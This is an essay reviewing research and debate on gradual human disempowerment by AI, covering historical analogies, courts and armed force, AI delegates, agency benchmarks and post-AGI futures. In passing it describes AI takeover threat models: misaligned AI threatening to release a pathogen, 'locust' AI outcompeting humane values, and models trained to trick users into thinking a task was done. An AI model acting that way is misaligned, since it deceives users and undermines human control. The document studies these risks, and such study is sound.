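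Many British landowners made fortunes from industrialisation, through coal under their fields or rents in growing cities, and the Duke of Bridgewater built one of the first industrial canals. W. D. Rubinstein's research on wills and estates found that landowners still made up about half of Britain's very richest people around 1880, a century after industrialisation began. They declined after that because cheap American grain reduced farm rents, more rural workers won the vote in 1884, and governments taxed inheritance more heavily. Historians long repeated an estimate that landowners sold a quarter of England's land in the few years around the end of the First World War, but John Beckett and Michael Turner later argued that the real figure was much smaller.

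The British case supports Millidge's claim that old owners can lose their position without anyone seizing their property. Property law stayed in force throughout, and the Grosvenor family still owns a good deal of central London. The comparison with AI is weaker because power in Britain passed to other people, whom the state needed as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Aristocrats could also join the new elite by going into business or marrying into industrial families, but people can't become AI systems, although Millidge hopes they will one day be able to merge with them.

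The East India Company came to India as a trader that needed local rulers' permission, and gradually took over a state. After it won two major battles, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's land revenue in 1765. The emperors kept their title for more than ninety more years, but the Company had the money and the army. This resembles Millidge's prediction that old offices could survive after the real decisions had moved elsewhere.

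Assadi draws a more hopeful lesson from India, because the British did not confiscate everything and some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. But owners kept their property on British terms. In 1793 the East India Company recognised Bengal's landlords as owners of their estates, provided they paid a fixed tax. Many fell behind, and the Company auctioned their land. Historians disagree about how much the Company's rise owed to its own strength and how much to the Indian bankers and soldiers who backed it, and about how badly British rule damaged Indian industry.

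The East India Company always needed Indians, who paid its taxes and made up most of its army. When much of the Bengal army rebelled in 1857, Britain temporarily lost control of a large part of northern India, and the British government abolished Company rule the following year. An AI-run company with machine soldiers would not face the risk of human soldiers rebelling.

The closest historical test of robustness is Japan's samurai, hereditary warriors who lived mainly on stipends from their lords. Japan was at peace for more than two centuries under the Tokugawa shoguns (1603–1868), so the samurai had hardly any wars to fight. They still received their stipends, and many became administrators. A privileged group can therefore keep its income long after its original job has disappeared.

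The income then disappeared within a decade. The government that took power in the Meiji Restoration of 1868 introduced conscription in 1873, and in 1876 it forced the samurai to exchange their stipends for bonds that paid most of them much less. Some rebelled the next year, and an army of mostly conscripts defeated them. Many of the government's leaders were samurai themselves, so sharing a background with the people in power was not enough protection. The same government gave farmers formal titles to their land. It made one kind of property more secure while abolishing another, which counts against Assadi's claim that owners protect one another's rights out of fear for their own.

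Historians disagree about whether the Restoration was a social revolution or a struggle within the elite, and about how far ordinary samurai fell, since many found work as officials, teachers or police officers. The larger problem with the comparison is that the Meiji state came to need more of its population, as it replaced a small warrior class with a mass of people it had to train and tax, whereas AI would allow a state to need fewer people. Neither Japan nor Britain shows what happens in that case.

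### Courts, elections and armed force

Judges decide what the law requires, and officials and police carry out their decisions. AI could take over much of this work, including drafting laws and deciding cases. The best reason to expect courts to keep protecting people is that the law applies general rules, so a company that wants judges to enforce its contracts has some interest in preserving courts that also protect tenants.

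But courts depend on others to carry out their rulings. By the 1830s the Cherokee had treaties with the United States and a written constitution, and in 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. The US army drove most of them out in 1838 anyway, because settlers and their political allies wanted the land and did not need the people living on it. Assadi thinks removal was a mistake that did Americans serious harm, since other tribes then had less reason to trust their offers, but that harm came too late to help the Cherokee.

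A government that no longer needed its citizens' work would have less to fear from strikes if it ignored an election result. Duvenaud thinks voters could lose control over policy even if governments respected the results. Politicians would promise to protect jobs, then find that they couldn't slow automation without falling behind other countries. Unemployed people would have more time to protest, and a government might restrict their freedoms to keep the state from collapsing. If everyone lived on payments from a fixed public budget, he says, voters would be like "baby birds cheeping", each competing for the others' food. He admits they might instead demand a larger budget together.

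Elections could still serve unemployed people because their votes count as much as billionaires' votes. As long as the official result determines who governs, rival politicians can gain by appealing to people without work. Millidge expects people's political power on Earth to outlast their economic power, citing the long growth of welfare states. Elections could therefore pass the robustness test, but only if someone with enough force makes losing incumbents leave office.

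State force today consists of soldiers and police officers who can refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days. Governments also have to be careful about mistreating the communities they recruit from. Automated forces would remove both limits.

Armed force fails the test most clearly, but better design might make it more robust. A constitution could divide control of automated weapons among several bodies, or developers could build weapons that refuse unlawful orders. Neither safeguard would depend on whether the state needs its citizens. These safeguards would have to be in place before one leader controlled the weapons, because that leader would have a strong reason to remove them.

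### Rules that might protect people

Moon and Boudreaux recommend considering a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. They say the minimum should depend on what each area needs to keep its decisions legitimate and reversible.

The exact wording of a rule meant to keep people in control would matter a great deal. On a committee of three people and four AI systems that decides by majority vote, a rule that at least three members must be human would change nothing, because the AI systems could still outvote the people. A rule that at least two of the people must agree to every decision would give the people a veto, but they still could not pass anything without the support of at least one AI system. To take back control, they would need a power they could use alone, such as the right to suspend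 the AI members by a unanimous human vote.

Some minimum-staffing rules have lasted a long time. Regulators still require two pilots on large passenger jets, although automation does much of the flying. The rule has lasted partly because it applies to every airline and passengers find it reassuring. A similar rule for air defence would be harder to keep if a rival country's machines could react before a human officer had read the warning.

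Kulveit and colleagues also suggest restricting AI ownership of assets, while Assadi wants AI systems to own property so that they have something to lose. The better policy depends on whether the AI systems have their own goals. If they simply follow their owners' instructions, they have no interests that property could serve, and letting them own it would only speed up the leakage Millidge describes. If they have their own goals and might rebel, Assadi's bargain is more attractive, but people would probably have to accept a shrinking share of the economy in exchange for safety.

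Restrictions on ownership would also have to cover arrangements such as the foundation with AI managers. Millidge would go further and stop anyone from creating AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially. He thinks this is feasible because companies have little reason to want such systems, and because regulation has held back nuclear power and genetic engineering. But he expects competition to push companies to give AI more autonomy over time, so even a strict ban might only delay the problem.

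Taxes on AI revenue could replace lost wages and, as Kulveit and colleagues propose, subsidise human participation in important sectors. The subsidy matters because a person who only receives a payment has no part in decisions. A government could save some of the revenue, as Norway does with its oil fund, so that payments didn't depend on each year's budget. A later government could still spend the fund, so citizens would need some way to stop it.

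Kulveit and colleagues also propose making democracy faster and more representative, but these aims can conflict. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, made up of 99 randomly selected members of the public and a chair, began work in October 2016. The referendum on abortion that followed took place nineteen months later, in May 2018, which is a long time if AI systems are changing an economy every few weeks. AI could help by summarising evidence and public comments, but then whoever controlled the summaries would influence the result. Duvenaud says institutions have to be improved while people still have real power, and that hardly anyone opposes improving them in principle.

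Douglas thinks red tape against gradual disempowerment is "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term". The incentive to evade such rules would grow as AI improved, and how long they lasted would depend largely on outside competition. The Tokugawa shoguns tightly restricted foreign trade and travel for more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853 and demanded access to Japanese ports. Today's governments already face powerful rivals, so their rules may fail much sooner. Even a few years could be valuable if people used them to secure stronger protections while they could still strike and the police were still human.

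### Which institutions can researchers judge now?

Property is the easiest to study. Historians and economists could collect cases in which a state took property from a group it no longer needed, such as the samurai and the Cherokee, and check whether other owners then invested less. If they usually kept investing as before, Assadi's argument would be much weaker. Researchers could also examine whether shareholders overrule managers less often at companies that rely heavily on AI, which would be an early sign of the loss of control that Millidge predicts.

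Legal researchers could compare how courts treat people with similar claims but very different economic importance, and how often officials carry out rulings in each group's favour. Public agencies could test rules that require human participation by running drills in which staff have to overrule an AI system and do its work themselves for a week.

Elections are harder to judge in advance, because every existing democracy still needs at least some of its citizens to work. No one can yet know whether powerful AI systems would treat the seizure of human property as a threat to their own. Armed forces can be only partly tested in advance. Military exercises can show whether automated weapons refuse an unlawful order, but not whether a president who controls their software would leave that safeguard in place.

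## Which kinds of AI alignment research would help?

An automated weapon that follows a president's every order is aligned in the usual sense of doing what its user intends, but citizens may still have good reason to fear it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) makes a similar point about AI in general and concludes that aligning individual systems is not sufficient. Critics reply that people with aligned AI would get good enough advice to see the danger coming and prevent it.

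### What each side has to assume

One critic makes this reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the 2025 paper. People would live on income from capital, which AI could invest for them, and governments could tax more than half of any money AI systems earned for themselves. People would also keep shaping culture, because they would pay for it. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful, superhuman assistants to warn them before they lost control. Such a small group, dealing with one another repeatedly, could probably agree to hold back. The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

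This argument is much stronger for leaders than for anyone else. The critic accepts that ordinary citizens could lose most of their influence, but counts that as a concentration of power. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. If a few dozen people made every important decision, humanity would not have lost control to machines, but everyone else combined would have very little influence.

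For the reply to work for everyone, ordinary people would need AI systems that tell them unwelcome truths about the long run. They would have to choose those systems over more flattering ones and act on the advice while they still had some power. Alignment would also have to become very good. The critic thinks it might, because millions of AI systems thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people would be working on it. If those systems were too misaligned to make progress, the main danger could be an ordinary AI takeover.

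Kulveit and his co-authors have to assume either that the pressure to automate is too strong for well-informed people to resist, or that people stop wanting good information. The critic sketches how the second could happen in a scenario where about 20 AI developers operate in several rival blocs and hundreds of other companies adapt their models for customers. Most customers come to prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. Some people still insist on truthful AI, but they are less keen to start AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. The scenario is not far-fetched, since Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations with disempowering potential.

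### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) named the optimists' central premise after a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have one.

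Applied to AI, the idea is that people start with nearly all the world's resources and can use aligned AI to copy whatever misaligned AI systems do to gain lasting influence. If AI-run funds get rich by building chip factories, pension funds can build them too. People would then keep roughly the share they started with.

The proof about games depends on both players having the same moves, and people and AI systems may not. An AI system that doesn't care whether anyone survives could threaten to release a pathogen, a threat people could not credibly make. People also have to spend some of their wealth on staying alive. Christiano worries about people who care little about the distant future, or who hand resources to a misaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

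A commenter on Christiano's post objected that some winning strategies may be too subtle for any person to understand, so an assistant limited to what its user understood would lose to one without that limit. Christiano replied that users would ask for influence they could later use however they liked, and would want to remain in control of it, rather than give narrow orders such as starting a car company. That could keep people competitive, but they would have to trust their assistants' decisions without being able to follow the reasoning.

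How much any of these differences matters depends on how far they slow the growth of human-held wealth. Suppose people own 99 per cent of all wealth and AI systems own the rest, which grows by 30 per cent a year. If h is the human share at the start, g the growth rate of human wealth and r that of AI wealth, the two are equal after T years:

T = ln(h/(1 − h)) / ln((1 + r)/(1 + g))

The figures below are invented to show the effect of the growth gap.

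| Yearly growth of human wealth | Years until the two are equal | Human share after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 2% |
| 20% | 57 | 64% |
| 27% | 197 | 97% |
| 30% | Never | 99% |

The starting share matters less than the gap between the two growth rates. If people's wealth grew by 10 per cent a year, the two sides would be equal after 28 years if people began with 99 per cent of the wealth, and after 13 years if they began with 90 per cent. People could miss their falling share because their own wealth would have grown about fourteenfold in those 28 years.

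The 27 per cent row could describe people who invest as well as the AI systems do but spend 3 per cent of their wealth each year. Ordinary spending would therefore reduce their share of wealth only slowly. A gap of 20 percentage points would need a bigger cause, such as savers being unable to buy into the fastest-growing companies.

A tax could offset even that gap. If a government took half of the AI systems' gains each year and gave the money to people, who then invested it, AI wealth would grow by 15 per cent a year. Human wealth would still earn only 10 per cent, but with the added transfers the human share would eventually level off at 75 per cent. The critic's case for taxation works in theory, but it depends on the government continuing to pay citizens it no longer needs.

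### AI delegates and bargaining tools

AI delegates that invest and negotiate for people could help them copy good strategies. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such delegates, and Ryan Greenblatt's *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025) makes them central to its proposals. The "intelligence curse" is the worry that states and companies will neglect people whose work they don't need, as some oil states do. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks misaligned AI is a greater danger than gradual disempowerment, and he wrote his list of proposals in about an hour and a half.

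He thinks that giving everyone a capable, loyal AI delegate early enough would mostly solve the problem. A delegate could invest its owner's savings competitively and warn when shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a government. To make delegates available, he would require AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models, so that many firms could compete to offer the most loyal version. Some countries similarly require telephone network owners to carry rivals' services. The AI companies would not have to publish their models, and separate controls would block uses such as designing bioweapons. He also wants to raise public awareness through transparency and demonstrations of what AI can do. More frequent model releases would help raise awareness and keep people's delegates from falling far behind the systems that AI companies use internally.

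Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, replies that companies and governments will have delegates too, and better ones. A large company can already hire better lawyers than most people who sue it, but its lawyers are human, so a clever opponent can sometimes outwit them. If the company could buy thousands of times more computing power than its opponent, the opponent might lose that chance. Even if every delegate were equally capable, a company's delegates could share information and work towards one goal, while those of individuals would have to reconcile many different goals. Kulveit still prefers a world with personal delegates to one without them, but thinks people would also need a state that is committed to empowering its citizens.

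AI delegates might make coordination much easier. Imagine that a new data centre would cost each of 10,000 residents $100. Nobody would hire a lawyer over $100, but delegates that cost a dollar each could organise a joint case worth $1 million. But each resident does best if the other 9,999 pay for the case, so a delegate loyal to one person might advise that person to stay out. The delegates could avoid this problem by pledging money only if enough others did the same. A delegate that could make and keep such promises would be more useful to its owner than one that looked for the best deal each time.

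Making bargaining easier does not give people anything to bargain with. Suppose that replacing an office worker would save her employer $40,000 a year. If the employer can dismiss her freely, her delegate has nothing to sell, but if she has a legal right to keep the job, the delegate could sell that right for up to $40,000 a year. The machine gets the job in both cases, but she is paid for giving it up only if she has that right. A commenter on Greenblatt's post similarly asked what a delegate could do for a labourer whom robots outperform at everything. The commenter also expected powerful institutions to take over or dismantle any system that gave everyone a loyal delegate. Another commenter replied that those institutions are rivals, and that some of them would gain by defending the system.

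*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu et al., 2025) describes an early experiment in which language models haggled over consumer goods. Different models got very different deals for the people they represented, and some overspent or accepted unreasonable offers. This supports Kulveit's worry about unequal delegates, at least for simple purchases.

Mediation looks more promising. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues had an AI mediator draft statements for small groups in Britain who disagreed about political questions. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. But such statements aren't binding, and whoever trained the mediator could influence which compromises people considered. Douglas's list, *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, therefore includes AI whose neutrality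 outsiders can prove, and ways for parties to reveal only what a deal requires. For example, a buyer and a seller could learn whether their price limits overlap without disclosing them.

### AI built to complement people

To encourage AI that complements people, Douglas suggests benchmarks that score a person and an AI system as a team, and more tools like Cursor, a code editor in which a programmer and an AI system work on the same files. He thinks developers neglect this kind of AI partly because training a model to trick users into thinking it did what they wanted is easier than training it to ask questions at the right moment. Tests with real users are also expensive.

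Douglas wanted this work to prolong the period when AI outperforms people but a person working with AI does better still. Douglas also hoped that attractive alternatives would draw some investment away from fully autonomous agents, and that records of healthy cooperation between people and AI might help developers build friendlier AI later. In the comments, Greenblatt doubted that the work would delay full automation by much.

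Greenblatt was not convinced. He argued that the best way to make AI more helpful to people is probably to make it more capable in general, which also brings full automation closer, and that better tools would attract more investment in AI. Douglas conceded that complementary AI might make the problem worse in some ways, but still thought it necessary for a solution. Another commenter argued that companies have a strong reason to automate the last tenth of a job, because they gain little from automating 90 per cent of it if they still have to employ someone for the rest. In a reply to Greenblatt's own post, someone who had co-written an essay on the intelligence curse thought that the race towards autonomous AI was about half due to culture and chance. On that view, a few good designers could change its direction.

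Tests of human and AI teams suggest that the window is narrow. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, teams did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. Teams tended to gain when the person was better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better, which is the situation Douglas wants to prolong. Teams also did better at creating content than at making decisions. The experiments used older AI systems, few of which were designed specifically to bring out what people do well.

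A simple calculation shows how a helpful partner becomes a burden. Suppose a person reviews an AI system's answers, corrects 30 per cent of the wrong ones, and mistakenly changes 5 per cent of the right ones. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, the person fixes 6 answers in every 100 and spoils 4, so the team gets 82 right. If the AI improves to 90 per cent, the same person fixes 3 and spoils 4.5, and the team gets 88.5 right. If c is the share of errors that the person corrects and w the share of right answers that the person spoils, the review stops helping once the AI's accuracy passes:

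c/(c + w)

With these numbers, that happens at about 86 per cent. If the AI showed more clearly when it was unsure, so that the reviewer spoiled only 2.5 per cent of its right answers, the limit would rise to about 92 per cent. So design can extend the window, as Douglas hopes, but the extra time may be short if AI accuracy keeps improving. Greenblatt's objection is stronger for jobs in which people can measure accuracy than for decisions that depend on what people want, where a person may know something that a more accurate AI does not.

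### Training and testing AI to support agency

Some researchers want developers to treat protecting human agency as a separate goal from doing what users ask. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew made an early case for this in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023). They argued that an AI system can change what its users intend, so it may satisfy every intention while leaving people with less and less control over their lives. They proposed that AI systems should estimate how their actions would affect people's future agency. Their simple simulations showed how an adviser could reduce that agency, but did not establish that real assistants do so.

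HumanAgencyBench, which Sturgeon and colleagues published in 2025, tests real assistants. It measures whether they:

- ask clarifying questions
- avoid manipulating the user's values
- correct misinformation
- leave important decisions to the user
- encourage learning
- maintain social boundaries

One language model writes the simulated requests and another grades the replies, so researchers can run thousands of tests cheaply. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the models they tested showed low to moderate support for human agency, and more capable models did not consistently do better. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, so a single total would have hidden an important weakness. Developers have since replaced most of those models, so the ranking may have changed.

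A benchmark like this gives developers a score to improve, which Douglas sees as a practical advantage. He guesses that AI companies don't care enough to build such tests themselves but would take easy steps to score well on one. Companies might also learn to pass the test without helping anyone, for instance by adding a clarifying question to every reply. Some of the standards are also disputable. An assistant that keeps its distance would score well on social boundaries, but Angela, the interview participant who called her chatbot a "big sister", might have felt less able to leave her partner without that chatbot.

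The larger doubt is whether supporting individuals increases their collective influence. An assistant could teach a user tax law without giving them any say over taxes. Heitzig and Potham propose training AI systems to increase a measure of people's power, but this has the same problem unless the measure covers what people can achieve together. These tests would be more relevant to gradual disempowerment if they included public tasks, such as helping a user object to a planning decision or find others who share a complaint.

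### Aligning institutions and groups

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) propose aligning AI systems and institutions at the same time. They think institutions lose track of what people value as information passes from one level to the next. For example, a user wants meaningful connection, the recommendation system records engagement, the company reports daily active users, and investors look at revenue. The investors may then be unable to tell an evening with friends from one of compulsive scrolling.

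Edelman and his colleagues attribute this partly to how designers represent values. A list of preferences records what someone chose but not why, so it doesn't show whether a choice was considered or driven by addiction. A written principle such as "be helpful" gives a reason but can be interpreted in different ways. When a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an assistant could read the principle as a reason to supply them or to refuse.

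One proposal is to use "thick models of value", which restrict what counts as a value without saying which values are right. One version counts only things that people consider part of living well, so getting rich doesn't count if money is only a means to something else. Moral graph elicitation applies this idea in interviews, where a language model asks people how a chatbot should respond to a difficult request, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply, such as whether the words were kind or supportive, instead of recording "pro-life" or "pro-choice". People who disagree about abortion may find that they agree on some of these considerations.

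Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Knowing what people value is also not enough, because institutions need a reason to act on what they learn, and gradual disempowerment threatens to remove that reason. For example, a platform that knew its users wanted close friendships could still earn more by keeping them scrolling. The approach would also give influence to whoever decides which statements count as values.

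It is easier to define what aligning an institution means if the institution has goals. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) offers a test for whether a group has goals. A group counts as a collective agent if a model in which it rationally pursues a single goal correctly predicts its behaviour, including when circumstances change. The last condition matters because anything can count as pursuing a goal if the goal is vague enough. For example, a rock can be described as an agent that is equally satisfied with every outcome.

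A group's goal can differ from those of its members. In a common design for learning systems, an "actor" chooses actions that a "critic" predicts will earn a high reward, and the critic aims only to predict accurately. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove for a simple case that the two together act as a single agent that aims at it. Groups of AI systems might similarly acquire a goal that nobody gave them.

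They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. Each citizen gained something from their own country's pollution, q, and suffered from the world total, Q:

U = aq − bq² − dQ²

The letters a, b and d stand for individual preferences. Jørgensen and colleagues lowered a by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new result of each vote. They then checked how well a simpler model, in which each country was a single agent with its own goal, predicted those results. For comparison, they measured the error from assuming that the changes had no effect.

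| Voting method | Error of the single-agent model | Error if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Voters pay for the cost their vote imposes on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Countries behaved almost like single agents under either of the first two voting methods, but with a random dictator, treating them as agents was worse than assuming no change. Jørgensen and colleagues offer this as a proof of concept, and they chose simple assumptions over realistic ones.

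A group can be a collective agent without serving its members. A country that always obeyed the same citizen would also pass the test, because that person's preferences would predict everything it did. The test could help researchers notice when a group of AI systems has begun to act as one, or check whether a company still responds to its shareholders. To learn anything about human influence, researchers would also have to measure whose preferences affect what the group does.

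The theory of composite agents that Douglas hopes for would also cover how institutions influence people. Democracies, for instance, work partly because their citizens want constitutions and elections. He calls the aim a "friendly Leviathan", a state that is neither absent nor too strong. Nobody has yet turned that aim into a definition that distinguishes good influence on citizens from indoctrination.

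### From research topics to measurable targets

Benchmarks for human-AI teams are the easiest to set up. Researchers can already measure how often people correct an AI system's errors and how often they replace its correct answers with wrong ones, then test which designs improve both. They can also run HumanAgencyBench on each new model, though they still need to check whether people benefit when a model scores higher. A trial could randomly assign users to different versions of an assistant for six months, then compare how well they make decisions without it.

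Experiments on bargaining between unequal delegates could also measure how much worse a person's deal becomes when the other side has ten or a hundred times as much computing power. Kulveit's group started such experiments but cut them back to almost nothing for lack of money. The same experiments could test whether coordination makes up for a lack of computing power, by having one company's delegate bargain with a thousand weaker ones that can make binding promises to each other.

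Work on groups is further behind. Jørgensen and colleagues have formally defined when a group acts as an agent, and Edelman and colleagues have listed what a good model of values should do, but neither provides a test of whether an institution is aligned with the people it shapes. Kulveit and his co-authors acknowledge that they lack a clear picture of the goal for aligning a whole civilisation. Greenblatt would leave such questions to aligned AI advisers. A commenter on his post doubted that AI which had learned to improve measurable scores would do genuine work on a question with no such score.

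## What future should this work aim for, and does it conflict with reducing other AI risks?

Researchers who want to prevent gradual disempowerment don't agree on what they want instead. Kulveit and colleagues write in *Gradual Disempowerment* that they lack a compelling vision of a society that uses highly capable AI while people keep meaningful influence. Douglas includes the search for such a vision in his research list, *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*. He asks for futures that are coherent, feasible and positive, though he expects a trade-off between how feasible a future is and how positive it is. He also wants nearer-term goals, such as a description of what the world would need to look like in three years for people to feel that things were going well.

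*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* (2026), a survey of proposals, points out that nearly all value systems count extinction and mass suffering as bad, but that people disagree widely about what would be good. The heads of AI companies tend to talk about curing diseases and solving energy problems, which few people oppose. Those achievements would not settle who governs, though, and some things stay scarce even in a rich society, such as sole control of a holy site that two religious groups both want.

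### Four candidate futures

In one possible future, people use AI to understand their options but make the important decisions themselves. Developers would build tutors and thinking tools and avoid autonomous agents. Supporters believe that making decisions is part of a good life and helps people deal with moral uncertainty, so they would turn down even a well-meaning AI government. But a company that waits for its board to meet may lose to one whose AI acts within seconds, so every serious competitor would have to accept the same limits on autonomous AI. Inspectors would also have to tell whether a supposed tool was running the company. The limits would be easier to defend for decisions where speed matters little, such as changes to a constitution.

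People might instead let AI look after them. At a workshop on life after AGI in July 2025, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued for "healthy asymmetric" relations between beings of very different power, like those between parents and children. An older proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, coherent extrapolated volition, would have an AI system work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, then act where their wishes agree. In either case, the AI systems would have to compete with systems that spent nothing on people, and keep caring for people who had lost the power to object.

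If people had something to offer, they might secure that care by bargaining with the AI systems. But as *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* notes, anyone who understood an AI system well enough to trust its promises could probably build an aligned one. The comparison with parents is also weak because children grow up and take over, while people in this future might stay dependent forever.

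Liberal pluralists would spread power among many communities, each free to pursue its own idea of a good life, and give everyone the right to leave. Enforcing that right would take an authority strong enough to overrule any community, and nobody could leave that authority's jurisdiction. Some communities might also outcompete the rest until little variety remained, even if nobody used force. A proposal called Stratified Utopia tries to reduce conflict by reserving the Earth and its surroundings for people who care about things like family and sacred places, while distant galaxies would go to those who want to create as much value as possible. Each group could get about 99 per cent of what it wants, but only if their wants stay that different and neither takes control of the division.

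Douglas also wants people to consider never building AGI. Of the four futures, this is the only one that would keep society dependent on people's work, and so preserve implicit alignment. But less capable AI could still replace many workers, and a ban would have to last as long as anyone knew how to build AGI. A country that secretly built it might gain a large advantage, so countries would want to inspect each other's data centres. Those inspections would become less reliable as chips got cheaper and training methods improved.

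Most proposals describe how a good future would work but include little about how to reach it. The survey describes the risk of a "last scramble" for power before any new arrangement is in place. Some people would therefore aim for a halfway stage, sometimes called viatopia, in which society is safe and keeps its options open while people work out what they want. But making society safe might require permanent decisions, such as those about global government, that people had meant to postpone.

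### Can good values survive competition?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the opening keynote at the July 2025 workshop and a longer public version later that month, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. He separates who does the work from whose values it serves. Parents who hire a guard for their children don't do the guarding, but the guard's work still serves their values. Carlsmith is confident that people will eventually be unable to compete as workers. AI systems could still work for human values, unless having those values makes the systems less competitive.

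Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about cases like arms races, where both sides would be better off with fewer weapons and so have a reason to make a deal. He worries more about rivals he calls locusts, which want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Locusts might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. People could not copy this strategy without destroying what they wanted the galaxy for, so the strategy-stealing assumption fails. They couldn't make a deal either, because burning resources is what locusts want. More ordinary disadvantages for people include refusing to lie, having fragile bodies to protect, and stopping to ask whether a plan causes suffering.

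A milder version of the problem could arise on Earth if AI-run companies reinvest everything they earn while people spend some of their income on living well. Suppose people start with 99 per cent of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 27 per cent a year while AI wealth grows by 30 per cent. Their share would barely change in 50 years, but after 500 it would be less than 0.1 per cent. A small difference in growth rates therefore leaves people plenty of time to act, as long as they notice it and still have the power to respond.

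The usual remedy is to restrict competition, such as by banning the creation of AI systems with locust-like values or limiting how fast anyone can expand. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need a good deal of this, but it frightens him because an authority that could enforce such limits everywhere might become tyrannical, or might be incompetent and end learning and growth. When an audience member said this sounded like what liberal democracies already do with capitalism, Carlsmith more or less agreed that his first answer was the right mix of control and freedom.

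He concedes that the locust example is slightly unfair, because he chose the rival that good values would lose to. The example shows that such a rival is possible, but not that one is likely to appear. A commenter estimated about an 80 per cent chance that defence will be easier than attack in space, and concluded that ignoring locusts would lose only about a fifth of the future's expected value. But easier defence protects whoever arrives first, which could be the locusts.

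Another audience member suggested that competition can reward goodness, since companies in a market compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve whoever has money. This is a good reason to worry about people's share of wealth even if they remain comfortable.

### Would AI successors be acceptable?

Some people would not see the end of human control as a failure. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error), argued in his 2023 talk *AI Succession* that people should prepare for AI to succeed them rather than resist it. People with this view, called successionists, often compare AI systems to children who outgrow their parents.

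Even successionists, who would welcome a worthy successor to humanity, can object to gradual disempowerment, because competition would select successors for their ability to win. Nick Bostrom has warned of a civilisation that keeps growing after it has lost consciousness, which he calls a "Disneyland with no children". Carlsmith thinks competition might eliminate consciousness if it turned out to be inefficient. He also thinks that any intelligent agent able to reflect on itself might be conscious, in which case even a ruthless AI world would contain experiences, though not necessarily happy ones. Nobody knows which is right, and a handover would be hard to reverse, so successionists have a reason to wait for better evidence.

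Douglas leaves the successor view off his list because he considers it a moral question outside the scope of the 2025 paper, and he thinks work on it is more likely to do harm. In an online discussion, he guessed that some successionists would accuse safety researchers of imposing their own narrow values on the future. He wrote that some people disagree irreconcilably about which values should govern the future, and that he doesn't know what anyone is meant to do about that.

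### Three workshops on life after AGI

In their announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the organisers of the July 2025 workshop asked which good outcomes, "if any", would be stable. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist, argued at the workshop that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly, because a state that sacrifices welfare can become stronger than one that protects it. Liam Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, replied with a model in which two rival states can both maintain their citizens' welfare. If Patell is right, people might fare better in a world with two AI powers than in one with many.

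Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI research organisation Transluce, made a more concrete proposal, which was to flood the internet with examples of AI systems acting on good values so that future models would learn from them. Schaeffer (2025) wrote in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* that he couldn't tell whether MacInnes's talk the same day was full of platitudes or clearly wrong.

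Duvenaud, one of the workshop's organisers, thought nobody had described an especially plausible path to a future that respects human interests. In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* (2025), he wrote that the best plan still seemed to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". He wished he and the other organisers had pressed speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* reports that he also worried the event would make it look as if experts were calmly handling the situation.

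The next workshop, held in San Diego on 3 December 2025, was about what would happen if people could control or align advanced AI. The draft programme in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* included a talk by Millidge on when competition leads to recognisable values. One point participants took from him was that many animals share human values, which suggests that competition does not always destroy them. This may not apply to AI, because animals that raise young and live in groups benefit from care and cooperation in ways that software that can copy itself might not.

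Participants also discussed the cost of paying everyone in the world a basic income. Giving 8.2 billion people $5,000 a year each would cost $41 trillion annually, more than a third of current world output. Someone who read about this objected that AI would create so much wealth that even 1 per cent of the AI companies would be enough. But 1 per cent of world output would cover this only once the economy had grown about 37-fold, and people might need the money long before then.

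One participant felt the group was starting to converge on useful ways of thinking, though nobody had good answers. Another said there had been little specific discussion of economics or politics after AGI, mainly because it is nobody's job to think about them.

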